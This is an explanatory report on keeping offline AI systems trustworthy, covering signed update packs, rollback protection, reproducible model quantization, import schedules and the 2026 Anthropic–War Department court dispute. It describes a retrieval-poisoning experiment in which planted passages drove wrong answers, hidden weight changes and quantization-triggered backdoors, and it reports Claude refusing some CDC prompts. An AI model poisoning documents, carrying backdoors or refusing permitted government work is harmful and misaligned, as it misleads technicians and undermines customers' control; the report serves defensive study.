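For the eleventh pack, the researchers chose 30 questions that the assistant had answered correctly and wrote five short passages for each, following PoisonedRAG. Each passage repeated the question and gave a wrong answer taken from another question of the same type. They added these 150 passages to the original 950 and signed the pack with the current key.

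Both checks correctly accepted it, since its origin and version were valid. Correct answers to the 30 questions then fell from 30 to 0. The assistant gave the planted answer 14 times, declined to answer 15 times and gave some other answer once. The planted answers are more dangerous than the refusals, because a technician who gets no answer will look elsewhere.

Checks on the answers barely helped. One filter blocked questions for which the search found nothing similar enough, but the planted passages were very similar because they repeated the questions. Two others looked for the answer in the retrieved text and used a small second model to check whether the text supported it. Together they stopped only one of the 14 false answers, because the planted passages supported the other 13.

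The experiment used one device, one small model for the poisoning test and a corpus of encyclopedia articles. The 150 false passages equalled almost 16% of the original number. An attacker with less room might not be able to add that many, and a careful editor would probably have noticed so many written to a template. The study doesn't establish how few would be enough for the attack to work. For simplicity, the researchers also created the signing key on the device, whereas a real publisher would keep it elsewhere.

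The researchers isolated the system with software, which reproduced the lack of a network but none of the physical risks of an air gap, such as USB drives and insiders. They also assumed, but didn't test, that an attacker couldn't reset the stored sequence number, forge a revocation notice or swap the files between checking and activation. Both work for securagen.ai, so they have a commercial interest in showing that offline assistants can be trustworthy. However, they released their code and data, and their result with the poisoned pack doesn't serve that interest.

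### What is harder without a connection

When a supplier discovers that somebody has stolen a signing key, it revokes the key and publishes a replacement. A connected computer receives the revocation notice at its next check, perhaps within hours, but an isolated one receives it only when a person carries it in, which may be weeks later at a site with monthly imports. Until then, the isolated computer will accept updates signed by the thief.

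An attacker who controls the low-side machine that collects updates can withhold the notice that signing keys have been revoked. The expiry date on TUF's root file limits how long this works. If the file is valid for a year, an attacker with enough stolen keys could keep signing updates for up to a year while blocking the replacement file. Staff can shorten that period by phoning the supplier before each import to ask for the current root version. The notice also needs a signature, since a forged one could make the site reject genuine updates.

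Revoking a stolen signing key doesn't remove updates the site has already installed. Staff have to find every update they accepted under that key since the theft, which requires a log of which key signed each update.

An expiry date is useful only if the computer knows today's date. Connected computers correct their clocks over the network. An isolated clock that drifts by a second or two a day is still accurate enough for expiry dates measured in weeks. A clock that resets when its battery dies, or that an administrator sets back, is more dangerous because expired updates then look valid. As a simple precaution, the computer can refuse any date earlier than the newest signed date it has accepted. A site can also get the time from satellites through a receive-only radio, but someone nearby can fake that signal, and the radio gives attackers another way in.

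If behavioural testing takes four weeks, an update that was valid on arrival may expire before staff activate it. TUF avoids a similar problem within one update by using the time recorded at the start for every expiry check. A site could likewise check expiry against the import date, but it should then ask the supplier again, just before activation, whether anyone has withdrawn that version.

Missing updates are harder to notice than bad ones. If a site has pack 41 and receives pack 43, staff know they missed pack 42. If nothing arrives, the sequence number doesn't help, as Feretzakis and Papaspyridis acknowledge. TUF addresses this by having the supplier keep signing fresh statements even when there is nothing new. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these heartbeats and describes them as by far the most controversial part of the design, because they guard against a fairly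 narrow threat.

Expiry dates should be taken more seriously at an isolated site, where one person with a disk may be the only source of information about new versions. But they need to be longer than on connected computers, because a statement of the latest version that lasts a day would expire before the import team had finished scanning it. If the supplier issues one that lasts 45 days for sites with monthly imports, an attacker can hide a new version for up to about six weeks before the computer raises an alarm. That is much better than never noticing, provided that the software warns staff when the date passes and doesn't wait for the next import to check.

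**Stored version numbers.** Protection against rollback depends on the computer storing the highest version number it has accepted. An attacker with administrator rights can change that number, and staff can reset it by accident when they restore a failed disk from an old backup. The computer will then accept any update issued since that backup, including versions with known flaws. Some security chips contain a counter that can only go up, which prevents this if the update software uses it. A cheaper measure is to keep a second copy of the version numbers on another machine or on paper, and compare the two after every restoration.

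An attacker can also raise the recorded version number so far that every later genuine update looks old, which TUF's *Security* calls a fast-forward attack. TUF software recovers by deleting the affected records once the supplier has replaced the relevant keys. At an isolated site, somebody has to carry in the new root file before the software can delete those records, and the site gets no patches in the meantime.

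### When the signer is compromised

The checks described so far fail if the supplier signs something it didn't mean to sign. SolarWinds unknowingly signed updates that had been tampered with, and a more elaborate system failed in the same way in May 2026.

Attackers broke into the release process of TanStack, a collection of packages for building websites, and published 84 malicious package files. According to SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for software builds, the packages came with valid signed records of how they had been built. The records named the right source code, build service and release procedure because the attackers had got their own code into that procedure and used its signing identity. The attack then spread to more than 170 packages, including some published under the name of the French AI company Mistral.

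SLSA argues that its third level, which isolates each build from other builds and from the signing keys, would have prevented this attack. Some reports had said that TanStack's packages met that level, but the build service behind them did not. SLSA has an interest in defending its own framework, but it concedes that no rule applied to the signed records afterwards could have stopped the attack, because the records accurately described a bad build.

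Requiring several signatures helps if the signers are independent. If an update needs two signatures out of three, but all three signers approve whatever the build machine produces, an attacker who controls that machine gets three valid signatures without stealing a key. Two signers who each build the software separately and compare the results give much better protection. If attackers steal enough root keys, TUF's designers expect recovery to be nearly impossible and advise assuming that the attackers have already installed malware.

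An isolated site could also add its own signature, with the high side accepting only files signed by both the supplier and the site's import team. The team would sign on a machine that never connects to the internet, so an attacker who had the supplier's key or controlled the low-side download machine would still need the second signature. That signature would only add delay unless staff properly checked the files before signing.

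### Rebuilding an update to check it

With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code with the same settings gets exactly the same file. An independent group can rebuild a program and compare its hash with the supplier's. If malware on the supplier's build machine has inserted code, the hashes differ. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) notes that over 96% of the packages in one version of Debian, a widely used form of Linux, are reproducible in continuous tests. Like SolarWinds' triple builds, reproducible builds don't help against malicious source code.

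Nobody outside the developer can realistically rebuild a model's original weights, because that would mean repeating the training. Most people who run models on their own hardware use a quantized version, whose weights are rounded to fewer digits to save memory. Often someone other than the developer does the rounding. The developer's signature then covers a file that the site never runs, and the converter's signature shows only who made the smaller file, not whether it is a faithful copy.

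Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of quantized models on Hugging Face. None recorded enough about the software and settings for an outsider to repeat the conversion, partly because the GGUF format has no field for the build environment.

Little information is missing, though. For eight files from four of these collections, Liu and Tsai supplied a compiler setting that affects rounding and the number of bits the converter had used for each part of the model, both of which the published descriptions had left out. Seven of the eight files then matched exactly on an ordinary PC processor. All eight came from one publisher, so the success rate may differ elsewhere. The publisher also has to supply the calibration data, a file of statistics that guides the rounding, because Liu and Tsai couldn't recreate it exactly from the same text.

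An exact match matters because untampered conversions on different computers can differ slightly, and an attacker can hide changes among those differences. Liu and Tsai estimate that roughly two million small changes to a model with about 1.5 billion weights could pass as normal variation. They also made small, targeted changes that altered the model's answer to a simple question and escaped all their statistical tests. The compiler setting that removes the variation had no measurable effect on quality in the one model whose quality they tested.

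The safest course for an isolated site is to import the developer's signed weights and convert them itself on the high side. A site without enough memory to do that can ask the publisher for the conversion settings and have someone else repeat the conversion. Neither approach protects the site if the original model is malicious. Researchers have also built models that behave normally at full precision and badly after quantization, so testing only the full-precision model is not enough.

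### Testing behaviour

Behavioural testing is the only one of these methods that examines how a model or a set of documents affects the answers. It also catches honest mistakes. Liu and Tsai cite a study that ran 327 quantized models and found that some official versions had defects with no outward sign. If the publisher had signed those versions, the signatures would still have been valid.

For document updates, a site can keep a set of questions with known answers and ask them before and after each import. This would have exposed the poisoned pack on the Raspberry Pi if the site's questions had included a few of the 30 targets. With 200 questions chosen at random, a site has about an 87% chance of hitting at least one target if the attack affects one possible question in 100, but only about a 2% chance if it affects one in 10,000. The site should therefore choose questions about the values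 that would do the most harm if wrong.

Good test results are weaker evidence for a model than for a manual, because a model can contain a backdoor whose trigger isn't in the test. Batzolis and colleagues add that a model can be built to pass safety evaluations and still cause harm in use. Testing is better at detecting regressions from the old version than at showing that the new one is safe.

The test results also apply only to the exact files that staff tested. Once a version passes, the site should record the hashes of its weights, tokenizer, templates and configuration, sign that list with its own key, and have the server check the files against the list before it loads the model. Otherwise somebody can swap a file after the last test, and the supplier's signature on the original will still be valid.

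## How long to wait before importing an update

While staff check an update, the site keeps running the old version with all its flaws. A longer wait gives other people more time to discover that a release is malicious, but it also gives attackers more time to exploit the flaws that the release fixes.

### The delay that a schedule creates

Suppose staff collect updates every T days and inspect them for d days before activation. A release can come out at any point between two collections, so it waits T/2 days on average, and at most T, for collection. With the inspection, the average delay is T/2 + d days and the longest is T + d.

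| Schedule | T | d | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly imports, two-week inspection | 30 | 14 | 29 days | 44 days |
| Weekly imports, two-day inspection | 7 | 2 | 5.5 days | 9 days |

If a program needs one serious security fix every 60 days, the monthly schedule leaves it with a publicly known, unpatched flaw about 48% of the time, compared with about 9% of the time on the weekly schedule. Halving the monthly interval to 15 days would shorten the average delay by 7.5 days and the longest by 15. Halving the inspection time would shorten both by 7 days but make the check less thorough.

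### Most known malicious releases last less than a week

In November 2025, the software developer William Woodruff argued for "dependency cooldowns", a rule against installing a package version until it has been public for a set number of days. Willison (2025) helped spread the idea. In eight of the ten supply-chain attacks Woodruff examined, someone stopped the attackers in less than a week, according to *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (2026). GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026, and concludes that waiting could have kept out most of the short-lived releases.

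Both samples include only attacks that somebody discovered, so the figures probably overstate how easy attackers are to catch. GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against a dormant backdoor or a compromised build system.

There is no agreement on how long to wait. Dependabot, GitHub's automatic updater, now waits three days by default, while the security company Snyk's tool waits 21 days before proposing an automatic upgrade. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, 135 of which had adopted a cooldown, or waiting period, by the end of April 2026. Where projects kept a general delay, 64.3% of the settings were seven days. That length may be common partly because warnings from security-checking tools prompted many of the adoptions, and one such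 tool, zizmor, uses seven days as its default. The study didn't measure whether the delays had stopped any attacks.

An isolated site that collects updates once a month will miss most short-lived malicious releases even without a cooldown. If a malicious version stays up for w days and the site collects every T days, the chance of collecting it is w/T. Malicious versions of the JavaScript packages chalk and debug stayed up for roughly two hours in September 2025, according to GitHub. The chance of collecting a version that lasts two hours is about 1 in 360 with monthly collection and 1 in 84 with weekly collection. A version that lasts a week has a 23% chance of getting into a monthly import. But a low-side mirror that copies new releases continuously will copy every malicious version, however briefly it stays up.

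A two-week inspection can also serve as a waiting period if someone checks just before activation whether the supplier has withdrawn the version. That wait doesn't protect the low-side machine, which handles the release first and so needs its own waiting period. If that machine skips releases less than seven days old, the average delay on the monthly schedule rises from 29 to 36 days, unless the site shortens its inspection to compensate.

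### What happens if everyone waits

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people who wait before installing updates rely on others getting hacked first. If everyone waited seven days, there would be no early victims to warn others, and some attacks might just be discovered a week later. The essay proposes that the package store hold each new release for a few days while scanners and volunteers examine it. Debian already does something similar, holding packages for 2 to 10 days before they move into its "testing" version.

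In a forum thread that carlana started about the essay, Woodruff replied that people who wait are relying on security companies, which have a financial incentive to find malware quickly, and that such companies had found the malicious LiteLLM release. This is a good answer for malware that a scanner can recognise, but LiteLLM is a weak example because its malware also crashed machines, which made people investigate.

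The objection matters less for an isolated site. Its high-side machines can't report anything to the outside, so installing a release early there wouldn't warn anyone. The site can still help others by reporting whatever its low-side inspection finds.

*Dependency cooldowns considered harmful* raises the more practical objection that a flat waiting period also delays fixes for known flaws. It argues that these flaws are a much more frequent problem than malicious releases. Several tools already make exceptions for this reason. Dependabot lets security updates skip the wait, and Hex, the package manager for Elixir, lifts it when the installed version has a published security warning.

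*On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (2025) supports updating old software. It examined Java packages that developers had left at old versions. Most upgrades would not have changed the number of known flaws, but 4,576 would have reduced it and 1,327 would have increased it. The comparison somewhat favors new versions, because people have had less time to find flaws in them.

### Attackers can start within hours of a fix

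Publishing a security fix also helps attackers find the flaw, because they can compare the new code with the old. WordPress, the website software, released an important fix on 17 July 2026. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) reports that attackers became active within hours. ELLIO's *wp2shell in the Wild* reports that the company's decoy servers were first probed at 08:12 UTC the next morning, and that mass exploitation followed in under 48 hours. Both companies sell protection against such attacks, but they were reporting traffic they had recorded.

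Patching quickly doesn't always help. *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (webhosting.today, 2026) reports that attackers used a flaw in cPanel, a control panel for web hosting, for 64 days before the public warning, though it notes that this timeline doesn't fully fit other public statements. If the timeline is right, even a site that installed every patch on the day of release would have been exposed for those 64 days.

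*A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026), another study of Java packages, found that projects usually adopted fixes through their routine updates and didn't speed up when a flaw became public. Most of the delay came before anyone had proposed the change. Automation shortened the delay but didn't remove it. An isolated site is likely to be slower still unless somebody has the job of reading security warnings and can order an extra import.

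### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. In October 2026, two PHP flaws, together called PHP2Shell, let attackers run their own code on some servers without a password. Both had severity ratings of 9.2 out of 10. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* that details leaked before the planned disclosure and that PHP released patches on 21 October.

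The first known attack attempt was on 17 October, days before the patches, and mass activity followed soon after their release, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Much of this activity was probing, however. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that one laboratory's decoys had recorded more than 50,000 exploitation requests from over 600 addresses by the morning of 26 October. A researcher at Perplexity had seen 35 attacks succeed, but on decoy servers set up to make the attack easy. Nobody had reported mass exploitation by that date, and the security company Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn its statement linking an attack on a European government agency to the flaws.

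Two days later, a more serious case became public. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes an attack the Israeli security company Dream had observed on 25 October. The attacker, probably linked to China, found about 19,000 firewalls with exposed management pages, narrowed them down to 240 suitable targets in four countries, and took full control of 25. Three of these were in an environment affiliated with the US government. The attack was selective, so it doesn't contradict the reports of no mass exploitation.

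AI very likely sped up this attack. Dream found Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code on the attacker's infrastructure, along with a hacking platform set up to use models from DeepSeek and Kimi. The style of nearly 40 scripts suggested that AI had helped write them. The attacker had built a custom exploit for one maker's firewall and was using it four days after the patch. It is unknown how many of those days AI saved, because there is no comparable attack without it.

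Some flaws remained hard to exploit even with AI. Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr said that after the whole industry had spent almost a week pointing AI models at PHP2Shell, there was still no reliable, indiscriminate exploitation. The attack corrupts the server's memory, which is hard to do reliably across machines with different configurations. But the security company Trail of Bits said it had an unreleased exploit that worked on standard configurations. A site defending against a state should assume that a capable attacker will have a working exploit within days of a fix.

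Under the monthly schedule, a patch released on 21 October would become active on 19 November on average and on 4 December at the latest. Under the weekly schedule, it would become active around 26 October, and on 30 October at the latest. On average, the patch would have come too late under either schedule to protect a connected firewall on 25 October.

One import also wasn't enough, because more flaws followed. *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported one on 26 October that did not get an emergency patch. On 23 November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described another that reopened a route to the same kind of attack. A site on the monthly schedule could have learned of the November flaw before activating the first fix.

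Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry overreacted to the flaw. A weekend of emergency work was probably too much for sites with no exposed PHP servers. But Irei also counts PHP2Shell among several flaws that AI discovered, and if AI keeps finding flaws faster, isolated sites will have to import urgent patches more often.

### How much time an air gap buys

Attackers scanning the internet for PHP servers in October could not reach any behind an air gap. Sanabria, a security commentator, advised organisations to patch internet-facing websites first and treat other PHP systems as low risk if untrusted networks can't reach them. Sanabria's examples of such low-risk systems included network storage devices and server-management systems, which an isolated AI site may well have. The advice is sensible for deciding what to patch first, but it doesn't account for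 malicious insiders.

To exploit a flaw inside the site, an outsider must first get something in, and the site's own imports can carry it. A malicious file may therefore arrive before the patch that would stop it. Suppose researchers disclose a flaw in the program that reads PDFs, and an attacker puts an exploit into a manual. If the site imports documents on the weekly schedule and software on the monthly one, the manual reaches the assistant after 5.5 days on average, and the fix after 29. Fixes for programs that open imported files should go in at least as quickly as the files do. If that isn't possible, staff can hold back that type of file until the patch is active.

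Old software also makes an attacker's later steps easier. The October attacker used PHP2Shell to gain a foothold on each firewall, then took full control through a Linux kernel flaw that had been public since May. On an isolated AI server, an old kernel flaw could let a malicious package with few permissions, or an insider with an ordinary account, threaten every document and model on the machine. Attackers keep using old exploits for this reason. F5's *CVE-2024-44000 LiteSpeed Cache Account Takeover Ranks in June's Top Threats* describes a flaw that was still popular with attackers at least eight months after it became public.

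Falling far behind on updates can also make an urgent fix harder to install. PHP released the October patches for four version lines, 8.2 to 8.5, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), so an administrator on any of those could install a small update. The firewalls in Dream's report ran 8.0.30, which is older than any of the patched lines. A site that skips routine updates for two years may have to replace a whole system to get one urgent fix. InfoQ also reports that operators spent the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP. An isolated site can save that time by keeping a current list of its software on the low side, if the list isn't too sensitive to store there.

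### Separate schedules for patches, software, weights and documents

A single import schedule is either too slow for urgent patches or too fast for model weights. The table gives one reasonable set of intervals for a site with a small import team. The intervals are illustrative because the research on cooldowns covers software packages, not weights or manuals.

| What comes in | Collection | Inspection | Average delay | Longest delay |
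|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent patches | Daily check for warnings, import when needed | 2 days | 2.5 days | 3 days |
| Documents | Every 7 days | 2 days | 5.5 days | 9 days |
| Routine software | Every 30 days | 14 days | 29 days | 44 days |
| Model weights | Every 180 days | 30 days | 120 days | 210 days |

A patch is urgent if ordinary users or imported files can reach the flaw it fixes, or if attackers are already using that flaw. Staff should import the smallest update that fixes it, since a small change is quicker to inspect and less likely to break something. They should still check the signature and version, and keep the old version in case the patch fails. An attacker who has taken over a supplier could label a malicious release "urgent" to get it imported sooner, so staff should confirm the flaw with a national cybersecurity agency or another independent source. While the patch is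 being inspected, they can switch off the affected feature or limit who can use it without importing anything.

The evidence for waiting is strongest for routine software, because many other people install and scan the same packages. A minimum package age of seven days, which is on the low side, would have kept out most of the attacks Woodruff examined.

Updating model weights is usually less urgent than updating software, because an old model has no equivalent of a published flaw that a small patch can fix. Waiting to import new weights is unlikely by itself to reveal a backdoor, since there is no record of outside users finding one within days. The wait is useful mainly because it gives the site time to run its own tests. However, newer models resist known prompt injections much better, so instructions planted in a manual may work on a two-year-old model but fail on its successor. A site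 that lets its model take actions based on documents therefore has reason to replace the weights more often than one that uses it only for translation.

**Documents.** A seven-day wait would achieve little for a pump manual that perhaps a few dozen sites use, because a false torque value may go unnoticed for months. Comparing the new revision with the old one takes minutes and is far more likely to reveal the change. Delay can also do harm, because a technician may follow an instruction that the manufacturer has already corrected. A safety recall should therefore be imported as quickly as an urgent patch, after someone has phoned the manufacturer to confirm it.

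## What control a supplier keeps over an isolated model

A supplier usually can't reach an air-gapped model, but it still decides what the next version will be like. In 2026, the US War Department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fought two court cases that depended partly on this difference. The rulings describe what a supplier can and can't do to a model in a classified system.

### What the two sides disagreed about

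Anthropic let the Department use Claude for most purposes, including offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Department wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in Washington.

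The two limits existed only in the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the Department used the model. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score. The monitor couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores.

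The Department feared that Anthropic would impose its views in some other way. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with the company, argued in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during an operation. He wrote that the Department would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that he also cited the company's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights".

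Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, and that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Before the designation, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Department that the company had no objection to that use.

The memorandum combined three claims that need different evidence: that Anthropic could access the running model, that it could shape the next version, and that the Department might not find hidden changes.

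### Anthropic could not reach the running model

Anthropic answered with sworn declarations from its chief science officer and from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector work. They said that once Anthropic hands the model over to the Department or one of its main contractors, the company can't access, change or shut down the model, or read the prompts. Michael had also warned of "drift", in which the model gets worse as Anthropic introduces new data, but a deployed model's weights stay the same however many questions people ask it.

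The Department produced no evidence against this. On 17 March, Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from model updates. The Department later told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern". On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the California court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to the model after deployment.

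"Undisputed" means that neither party contested the point, and Lin did not inspect the systems herself. The lack of dispute is still good evidence here, because the Department was well placed to find a hidden connection. It had its own audit of Anthropic's software and never told the court that the audit had found anything.

The finding covers Anthropic, but not every company that helps run the model. The Department used Claude Gov through partner companies' platforms, and whoever administers a server can switch off the model on it or replace its files. At a site that runs its own machines, only the site's staff can do this. On a classified cloud, the cloud provider's staff may also be able to, so a customer should ask each company involved what access it has.

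A supplier can also stop a product without any connection if it plans the stop in advance. For example, an inference server that checks a licence file with an expiry date will shut down on that date unless somebody carries in a new file. Neither ruling suggests that Claude Gov had such a licence. An isolated site can avoid the problem by insisting on a licence that doesn't expire.

### The next version comes from the supplier

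After dropping the claim about access, the Department concentrated on "poisoned" updates. It argued that Anthropic could secretly train its own moral and policy judgments into a new model before delivering it. Anthropic replied that the Department controls every update. Claude models can't be patched like ordinary software, so the company has to train a new model to replace the old one. The Department and its cloud providers test each new model and must approve it before it goes into use.

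Complete replacement gives the customer control over when the model changes, because nothing changes until the customer installs the new one. But the customer can't take one improvement and leave the rest. An agency that wants better translation also gets every other change the supplier made in training. Software can list the altered numbers in a revised manual for an engineer to check, but nobody can produce a list like that for a new model.

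The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, gave this influence much more weight in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, decided on 25 September 2026. Judge Gregory Katsas described how Anthropic builds limits into the model itself. The company has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and it trains the model to follow a written constitution of principles. Katsas added that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

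Anthropic told the court that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". According to Bot Mutiny, the majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version. The Department would eventually have to accept new versions because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

The majority was right that the Department would go on depending on Anthropic, but the influence this gives Anthropic works slowly. If a supplier refuses to deliver a new model, the old one works just as well the next day, and a worse model does no harm until the customer installs it. A supplier therefore can't use an update to interrupt an operation already under way, which was the danger Michael had stressed most.

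The pressure to update grows over months as the old model falls further behind newer ones. The government seems to have felt this pressure. In April, weeks after the designation, the National Security Agency, part of the War Department, had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model, according to news coverage that the California court cited.

### Testing finds refusals more easily than hidden changes

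Before approving a Claude model, the Department and its cloud providers give it prompts that imitate real tasks. They compare its answers with people's and with baseline results from models. Anthropic responds to feedback but doesn't run or supervise the tests.

Lin noted that the Department had offered no evidence that these tests would miss a vulnerability. The Department had even relied on Anthropic's description of the tests in its arguments. This settled the legal point, but it doesn't show that the tests would find a well-hidden change, and research on backdoors gives good reason to doubt that they would.

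Refusals are the easiest restriction to find because the model openly declines the task. Suppose a site gives a new model 3,000 varied prompts from one kind of work, such as translating intercepted messages, and the model refuses none. If it typically refused one such task in 1,000, it would refuse none of the 3,000 only about 5% of the time. Testing 20 kinds of work this way takes 60,000 prompts, or about a week on one machine at ten seconds per prompt. Software can pick out most refusals, so the test needs little staff time.

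The clearest example of a refusal in the California record involves the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In 2025, Claude refused some of the CDC's prompts because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Nothing in the record suggested that the CDC suspected malice. Testing the model with the CDC's own prompts would probably have revealed the problem before anyone relied on it, but the problem would still have needed a fix, which involved Anthropic, its partners and the government. On an isolated network, such a fix might have meant importing a different model.

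A model that does a task badly is harder to catch than one that refuses it, because there are no refusals to count and a deliberate weakness can look like an ordinary one. A customer who distrusts the supplier may also mistake an ordinary error for sabotage.

Judges on the Washington panel raised this uncertainty at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions apply to all large language models. In California, the Department conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other black-box model, so its only remaining reason to single out Anthropic was its distrust of the company.

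When testing can't rule out tampering, a customer can reasonably consider whether the supplier has a motive. Even a Lawfare article that found serious legal problems with the designation accepted that Claude raises concerns about vendor reliability from the government's perspective. But an open dispute is weak evidence of a secret plan to tamper with the model, because a company with such a plan would have done better to sign the contract and keep quiet.

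### Why the two courts disagreed

The courts reached opposite results mainly because the two laws define "supply chain risk" differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Decision | 27 August 2026, designation unlawful | 25 September 2026, designation upheld 2 to 1 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
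| What that party may do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |

Lin read the first law as aimed at covert acts and hacks, not at a company that openly insists on contract terms. She wrote that many suppliers of defence software could try to slip unwanted functions into an update, but she saw no reason to suspect that Anthropic would. She also ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public statements and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. The Department remained free to choose another supplier. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the Washington case, says the company had never challenged that right.

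Katsas and Rao held that the second law requires no bad motive. They accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this reading, a restriction that a developer openly trains into its model can count as manipulation if it stops the product from doing what the customer wants. The majority did not dispute Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, and it rejected Anthropic's claims about free speech and fair procedure.

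Bot Mutiny reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" must be read alongside words such as "sabotage" and so covers only acts meant to subvert and deceive. She thought the law did not apply to a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her warning has a technical basis, because developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, and the majority's definition could cover any developer that does so.

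Whichever reading is correct, it matters to a security team whether the supplier discloses a restriction or keeps it secret. The team can test for a restriction and use another tool for the affected task only if it knows the restriction exists.

The government had already told the appeals court that the two designations were separate actions under different laws, so Anthropic's win in California doesn't cancel the other designation (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the Washington case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

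The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on 20 November, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Reducing dependence on a supplier

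An air gap ends a supplier's remote access immediately, but ending dependence on the supplier takes much longer. In February, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had many other vendors to choose from. The Department still allowed up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems. Trade associations told the California court that some contractors would have to re-engineer what they sold to the government.

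There are several ways to reduce this dependence, and each has a cost.

| Remedy | What it provides | What it doesn't provide | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance testing | Warning of refusals and worse answers before activation | Proof that there are no hidden triggers | Staff and machine time for every version |
| Keeping the old version | A fallback that already works | Newer abilities or fixes | Spare hardware, and the old model's known weaknesses |
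| Holding the weights, with the right to use them | A current model that the supplier can't take back | A successor | A higher price, and guarding the weights against theft |
| Open-weight models | Freedom to run and usually modify the model | A promise of future versions | Skilled staff, and possibly a less capable model |
| Several suppliers | An alternative if one refuses or fails | Independence from suppliers as a group | Separate testing and integration for each model |
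| Contract terms | Notice, continued use and a legal claim | Detection of secret changes | Negotiation and a higher price |

Most isolated sites should start by keeping the old version and testing the new one, because these steps need the least cooperation from the supplier. A disk that holds 140 gigabytes costs little. The site must also keep the matching server software, tokenizer and prompts, and should restart the old model occasionally to check that it still runs. Keeping both versions loaded so staff can switch immediately takes roughly twice the graphics memory.

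A customer that stores a model's weights on its own disks doesn't necessarily have the right to use them. A contract may forbid the customer from changing the weights, or require it to delete them when the contract ends. The Department has a published strategy for acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI systems. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) argues that the Anthropic dispute made this strategy conflicted, and that the Department pursued it through threats and punitive measures.

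A developer that sells access to a closed model is likely to charge a lot for permanent rights to it, partly because every extra copy of the weights could be stolen. With the weights and the right to modify them, a customer could try to remove an unwanted refusal by fine-tuning. But few customers could train a successor, which takes far more data, computing power and expertise, so the model they own would gradually become outdated.

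An open-weight model, which NVIDIA promotes for air-gapped agencies, usually comes with a licence that lets the site modify it. The site still depends on the publisher for new versions, and the publisher can stop releasing models or change the licence. The site also has to do work that a supplier's engineers would otherwise do, such as fixing a fine-tuned model that has started to give worse answers.

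The Department moved toward using several suppliers in May, when it announced agreements with eight companies. A model can be replaced even in an established product. One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competing model for a contract with the US Food and Drug Administration.

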